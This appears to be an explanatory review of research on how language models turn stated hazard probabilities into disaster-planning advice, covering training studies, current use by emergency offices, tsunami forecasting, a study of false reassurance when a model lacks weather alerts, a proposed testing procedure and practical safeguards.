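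To create the training answers, the researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, with no payoffs in the prompt, and averaged the results. They then worked out which action had the best expected payoff at that probability. The model learned to repeat its original estimate and choose that action, either as a short answer or with the calculation written out. The training never used actual outcomes, so a model that estimated a 30 per cent risk at 10 per cent would learn to hold in the example above, which is the wrong action even though it fits the estimate. The method teaches a model to act consistently with its estimate, but a planner would still need a good forecast.

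Five subjects, including the risk of wildfire in a region of Algeria, appeared only in the final tests. Short-answer training reduced the mismatch between probability and action for every model in every test. For five of the six models, the error on unfamiliar subjects was within 3 percentage points of the error on familiar ones, and the sixth did better on the unfamiliar ones. The training also made the probabilities steadier when payoffs appeared, though they still shifted two to three times as much on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones.

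Models made more errors on unfamiliar kinds of payoff. When the training left out a whole class of versions, such as both protective action and insurance, models trained on short answers still chose wrongly in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. Training with written calculations brought the error below 2 per cent for three models on familiar versions. But on unseen classes, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when prompted to reason step by step. These models had partly learned the formats instead of the general rule.

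Yamin and colleagues also trained models to detect when a prompt left out one of the costs. Before training, models that answered directly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, correctly in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, they did so in 85 to 99.7 per cent. But the trained models made worse decisions when the information was complete, so the researchers used one model to check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another, which had been trained only on the decision. For five of the six models, this combination handled 88 to 99 per cent of cases correctly.

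These gains seem to conflict with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that instruction examples matter less than pretraining. The results probably differ because Itzhak and colleagues swapped general collections of examples not designed to correct biases, while Yamin and colleagues trained models on the exact skill they then tested.

The method is most useful to an organisation that must run a small model on its own computers, for example to keep its data private. Larger models have less to gain, since GPT-5.5 with reasoning already chose the right action every time in the test where Sun and colleagues gave it the probability. The results are also limited evidence about disasters in particular, because the paper combines the wildfire cases with the four other unfamiliar subjects, which include online shopping and heart disease. The model also had to estimate wildfire risk from weather readings,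 whereas a planner would usually give it a forecast.

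## How should a disaster planner use and test a model?

Few planning offices could retrain a model. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. Even an office that small can choose which tasks to give a model, test its advice before an emergency and check its advice during one.

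### Where offices already use models

Disaster management has four phases. Mitigation limits the damage from future hazards, for example by strengthening a bridge. Preparedness includes plans, exercises and warnings. Response is the rescue and relief work during a disaster, and recovery is the rebuilding afterwards.

So far, emergency managers use language models mostly for office work. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital, the organisation behind Greenberg and Anderson's report, consulted 49 people from 37 public bodies, charities and research institutions. Those who used AI mentioned language models most often, for tasks such as research, note-taking, translation and drafting. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses them at night to research the plans he works on by day. Another uses them to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations in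 hours instead of several days.

| Phase | In use | Prototypes and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Little so far | Spotting worries about unsafe infrastructure on social media; ranking projects by their likely benefit |
| Preparedness | Researching plans, writing exercises | Drafting evacuation plans; early warning of extreme weather |
| Response | Taking notes, translating, drafting action plans, answering the public | Sorting incoming reports; writing rescue plans |
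| Recovery | Preparing requests for federal disaster declarations | Helping survivors apply for aid |

Some agencies also offer chatbots to the public. The Red Cross used one called Clara to counter conspiracy theories during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. Reporters tested the chatbot of California's fire agency, Cal Fire, with different wordings of the same question. It listed items when asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but a question about a "go bag" produced only a link to a website or a reply that it was not sure, according to LAist's *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*.

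Most of the more ambitious systems are still at the research stage. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes prototypes for all four phases of disaster management, including models that draft escape plans. *Large language model applications in disaster management* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that few of the 70 studies it reviewed went beyond the response phase. Newer prototypes include *SIREN* (2026), a group of language-model agents for extreme-weather warnings, and a tool that filters and sorts disaster reports, described in Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026).

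Companies also concentrate on response. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 AI products that might help emergency managers. About 53 per cent were for response, 36 per cent for recovery and only 12 per cent for preparedness. In a 2025 survey the report cites, 11 per cent of local offices and 11 per cent of state offices had their own AI. Jensen and colleagues say research is still needed on whether language models can support emergency management effectively.

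Official figures probably understate how much staff use these models. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most agencies forbid generative AI but that experts think its use is already widespread. In October, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's incorrect graphic of where a hurricane might bring a jet of high winds. Some of the people Aspen Digital consulted use personal accounts for work, and managers worry that less experienced staff will miss a model's mistakes.

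A hazard's stated probability matters little when a model takes notes or translates a leaflet, but much more when the model identifies triggers for action, a use several participants hoped for. One expert suggested giving a model the emergency plan and the latest situation report, then asking for the day's critical tasks. If the situation report includes a 10 per cent chance of flooding, the model's list depends partly on how much weight it gives that number.

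### Forecasts that supply more probabilities

Planners will have more of these numbers to put into prompts as forecasting improves. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (Oishi, Furumura and Imamura, 2026) describes GenTEW, a prototype that predicts how far a tsunami will flood inland. Most tsunami warnings today give a single predicted height at the coast. A single predicted flood line on land could be worse than none, because people just outside it might think they were safe.

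GenTEW is a diffusion model, the kind of AI used to generate images, and it gives no advice. Oishi and colleagues trained and tested it on about 2,000 simulated tsunamis. It takes measurements of the waves offshore and produces 51 possible flood maps in about 38 seconds. Its probability that water will reach a given depth at a building is the share of maps in which it does. *MW-Nowcast* turns its rain forecasts into probabilities in the same way.

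The researchers tested GenTEW on wave measurements from the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Using the first 25 minutes of data, it estimated the probability that water at least 2 metres deep would reach each of four schools near Sendai. The tsunami reached the coast there about an hour after the earthquake.

| School | Forecast chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano | 98% | Severe damage |
| Arahama | 86% | Severe damage |
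| Higashi-rokugo | 59% | Severe damage |
| Okada | 14% | No severe flooding |

If the action threshold for evacuating Okada had been 5 per cent, like the river town's, leaving would have been the right decision even though severe flooding never came.

The forecast is least precise at low probabilities, where many evacuation thresholds lie. The four percentages match 50, 44, 30 and 7 maps out of 51, so the smallest chance above zero that GenTEW can show is one map in 51, or about 2 per cent. Even if no map shows a flooded school, the model could give a chance as high as about 7 per cent with unlimited maps. A planner with a 5 per cent threshold should therefore not enter "0 per cent" in a prompt. Generating more maps would make the forecast more precise, if there is time.

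### When the model cannot see the warning

A model cannot weigh a hazard that is missing from its input. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measures what happens when an assistant has no access to official alerts. Fadurudeen had been testing Stormwise, an assistant he built, during a flash-flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. A version without access to the alerts reported that none were active, when there were two.

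He then recorded real alerts from the US National Weather Service over four days in October 2026 and built 117 cases from them. An alert was active in 69 cases, there was none in 32, and the other 16 were for places outside the United States that the service doesn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case under five conditions. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it told the user that there was no alert or no danger when an alert was active, and as a false alarm if it rated the danger above "none" when there was no alert.

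| What the model received | False reassurance | False alarm | False alarm rated moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and Stormwise's own prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt, no alerts | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| The same, with an instruction to admit that it could not see alerts | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
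| Only "What should I do to prepare in" the place | 0 of 69 | Not rated | Not rated |

The zero in the last row is not a success, because the model always replied by asking what the user was preparing for. (Three answers are missing from the first row because the system failed to produce them.)

Without the alerts, the model often made real dangers sound mild and quiet days sound risky. Giving it the alerts ended the false reassurance but not the false alarms, though nearly all the remaining ones were minor. Adding a sentence to the neutral prompt that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut false alarms from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing that sentence from Stormwise's longer prompt made almost no difference, so other parts of that prompt must also have helped.

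Telling the model to state what information it lacked did not work, since it did so in only 12 of 69 answers. The small rise in false reassurance could easily be due to chance. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". By the same logic, a planner who has no forecast should say so in the prompt instead of leaving the likelihood out.

This experiment tests the effect of missing information, not of a changed probability. No prompt included a 10 or 30 per cent chance of a storm arriving, so the results can't show whether the model gives such numbers too little weight.

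The labels are also uncertain. Fadurudeen, who built the system, labelled every response himself. On his first pass, he counted 6 of the 66 answers from the full system as false reassurance. He then wrote more detailed categories, which reduced the count to zero. A rate of 6 in 66 would still be far below 38 per cent, but a second rater should check the labels. The sample contained no alerts of the highest severity. It probably also missed many short-lived ones, such as tornado warnings, because the computer that collected the alerts was asleep 77 per cent of the time.

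### A test with 480 answers

A planning office can run the missing experiment on likelihood. The version below needs 480 answers, 20 for each combination of eight probabilities and three wordings. Fadurudeen's main study used 585 requests and cost $4.73, so 480 would cost about $4 at the same rate. Longer answers or a more expensive model would raise the cost.

The office first fixes the scenario, including the costs and losses. In the river town, evacuation might cost $1 million and prevent $20 million in losses, including deaths and injuries. The prompt should also state how deep the flood would be and that the only road out closes tonight. Without that deadline, a model could sensibly recommend waiting for the next forecast. The model answers "evacuate", "wait" or "uncertain" and explains its choice in about 250 words.

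The office then chooses eight probabilities from 0.1 to 80 per cent, with some on each side of the 5 per cent threshold. Exactly 5 per cent would be a poor choice because both options would cost the same on average there. The last column shows invented results for one wording.

| Stated chance of flood | Average loss from waiting | Cheaper on average | "Evacuate" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
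| 0.1% | $0.02 million | Waiting | 0 |
| 1% | $0.2 million | Waiting | 0 |
| 2% | $0.4 million | Waiting | 0 |
| 4% | $0.8 million | Waiting | 0 |
| 10% | $2 million | Evacuating | 3 |
| 30% | $6 million | Evacuating | 12 |
| 50% | $10 million | Evacuating | 19 |
| 80% | $16 million | Evacuating | 20 |

The three wordings should describe the same risk over the same period. One could give the chance that the town floods, another the chance that it stays dry, and the third both. Words such as "unlikely" belong in a separate test.

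Each answer should come from a new conversation that uses the office's usual settings. If those settings remove nearly all randomness, the 20 answers may be almost identical. Changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the town's name, would then be more informative than repeating the question.

The planner should then plot the share of "evacuate" answers against the stated probability, with a separate line for each wording. "Uncertain" answers need their own plot. If the lines are far apart, the wording is affecting the advice.

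The switch point is the probability at which half of the answers recommend evacuation. In the invented results it is about 25 per cent, five times the action threshold, so the model behaves as if a flood would cost only four times as much as an evacuation. The figure in the prompt is twenty times.

Twenty answers leave a lot of uncertainty about each point. At 30 per cent, the model recommended evacuation in 12 of 20 answers, or 60 per cent. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share about 95 times in 100. Fadurudeen used Wilson's formula for this, where *x* is the observed share, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96:

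$$\frac{x+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{x(1-x)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *x* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, this is (0.696 ± 0.235)/1.192, or about 39 to 78 per cent. The test therefore cannot show whether the model usually recommends evacuation at a 30 per cent chance of flooding.

| "Evacuate" answers | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5 to 36% |
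| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39 to 78% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76 to 99% |
| 36 of 60 | 60% | 47 to 71% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50 to 69% |

In the invented results, the whole interval is below half at 10 per cent and above half at 50 per cent, so the switch point is between those probabilities. Both are well above the threshold, which means this model waits too long. If the three wordings give similar results, the office can combine them into 60 answers at each probability. Asking more questions between 10 and 50 per cent would locate the switch point more precisely than repeating the ones at 0.1 or 80 per cent.

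A model might pass this test only because it switches near 5 per cent whatever the stakes. To check, the office can reduce the loss to $5 million, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent, and run the test again to see whether the switch point also rises.

The office can use the same 480 explanations to check whether the model mentions liability and vulnerable groups less often at lower probabilities. The prompt should not mention either topic. Before reading the explanations, the office should write down what counts as a mention, such as a specific legal duty or a specific step to help people who cannot leave on their own. Two people should then code the explanations separately, with the stated probability hidden.

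A keyword search would save time but could be badly wrong. A search for "liability", for example, would miss "the operator could be sued". Fadurudeen first used an automatic search for text patterns to detect false reassurance. It found only 4 of the 57 cases he later identified by reading, and 17 of its 21 detections were mistakes. Its results also suggested that telling the model to admit its blind spot had reduced false reassurance, but his own labels did not support this.

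It is also better to compare counts between answers that give the same advice, such as those that recommend evacuation at 30 and at 80 per cent. Wheelchairs and ambulances are more relevant to an answer that recommends evacuation than to one that recommends waiting. If mentions of them rise when the stated likelihood goes from 2 to 50 per cent, the change of recommendation may explain the rise.

A model that does well in one tidy scenario may still give poor advice in a real flood. In *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers similarly warns that sales demonstrations often use controlled scenarios and clean data. An office could repeat part of the test with documents from a past flood, including the irrelevant and contradictory ones. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier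 changes the model.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Making a model more cautious can raise total costs, because needless evacuations cost money too. Suppose the river town faces 100 flood forecasts and 10 of the floods happen. With one model, the town evacuates for 9 of the floods and for 27 false alarms. The 36 evacuations cost 36 units and the missed flood costs 20, for a total of 56. With a more cautious prompt, the town evacuates for all 10 floods but also for 54 false alarms, which costs 64. The cautious prompt would be cheaper if a missed flood cost 40 units, because the totals would then be 76 without it and 64 with it.

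False alarms may also make people less willing to respond next time, although the evidence is mixed. Fadurudeen cites Trainor and colleagues, who found that a county's rate of false tornado alarms predicted how people responded to warnings. He also cites Lim and colleagues, who concluded from surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

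Some models already overreact to moderate probabilities. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) had language models order stock for a factory, importer, wholesaler and retailer in a simulated supply chain. A first warning gave a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon would close the import port for three days. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30 per cent.

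A port closure would cut off about 12 units of stock, so a simple rule based on expected loss adds 6 units when the chance of closure is 50 per cent. The models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a supply chain that followed this rule. On average, the warnings raised costs in all four models' supply chains, though the rise was statistically clear for only two. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably reduce their costs.

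This experiment is unusual because the stated probability of a hazard changes, but it does not isolate the effect of likelihood. By the time of the update, new orders could no longer arrive before the closure, so the models had other reasons to change their orders. Ordering goods is also very different from moving people. Joo and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kuai and colleagues with the opposite result, where models reading hurricane forecasts often set a port's alert level too low. An office should therefore find out which way its model errs before trying to correct it.

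The simplest safeguard is to calculate the action threshold outside the model. A spreadsheet can then compare the threshold with the forecast, which avoids the risk that a model does the calculation correctly but recommends the opposite action. Jensen and colleagues found that most AI products stop working without an internet connection, but a threshold written on paper is still available in a power cut. The model can still draft the announcement or look for gaps in the plan.

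The rule requires someone to put a value on deaths and disruption before the emergency, and others may dispute that value. It also depends on the forecast's accuracy. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states the rule for a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 4 per cent chance happen 4 per cent of the time. If they really happen 8 per cent of the time, the river town's spreadsheet will show "wait" when it should show "leave". This safeguard may add little for strong reasoning models. In the simplest tasks set by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors at any of nine thresholds when they reasoned first.

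To prevent omissions, the office could use a fixed checklist that requires every answer to cover people who need help to leave, legal duties that apply at any probability, and the latest time at which each group can still move safely. Answers would then take longer to read and might include vague warnings that don't apply. The checklist may also change the recommendation, since a model that has just described frail residents might recommend evacuation sooner. Fadurudeen's results show that the effect of an added instruction is hard to predict, so the office should run the 480-answer test with the checklist in the prompt.

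When the forecast is uncertain, it helps to show the model's advice at several probabilities. If the forecast is 10 per cent, the planner could also ask about 5 and 20 per cent. Identical advice at all three suggests that small errors in the forecast don't matter much, while advice that goes from "evacuate" to "wait" as the risk rises is unreliable. But several answers take longer to read in an emergency, and officials already complain of having to filter out too much information. Someone could also choose the probability that gives the answer they wanted. Preparing a table of the answers in advance avoids most of the delay, but the office must update it when a road closes or a hospital fills up.

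The last safeguard is to leave the decision to a named official who is accountable for it. Greenberg and Anderson include this among their principles for using AI and describe one jurisdiction where an experienced planner checks a model's assessment of emergency plans. An official may know something that wasn't in the prompt, for example that the nursing home's only bus has broken down.

Checking the model's advice takes time, and it works only if the official can recognise bad advice. A tired official may approve whatever the model recommends, and one who fears blame for a needless evacuation may wait too long. The official should therefore write down a decision, and the probability and losses it is based on, before seeing the model's recommendation. If the two differ, the official can see whether they were based on different figures or whether the same figures led to different conclusions.
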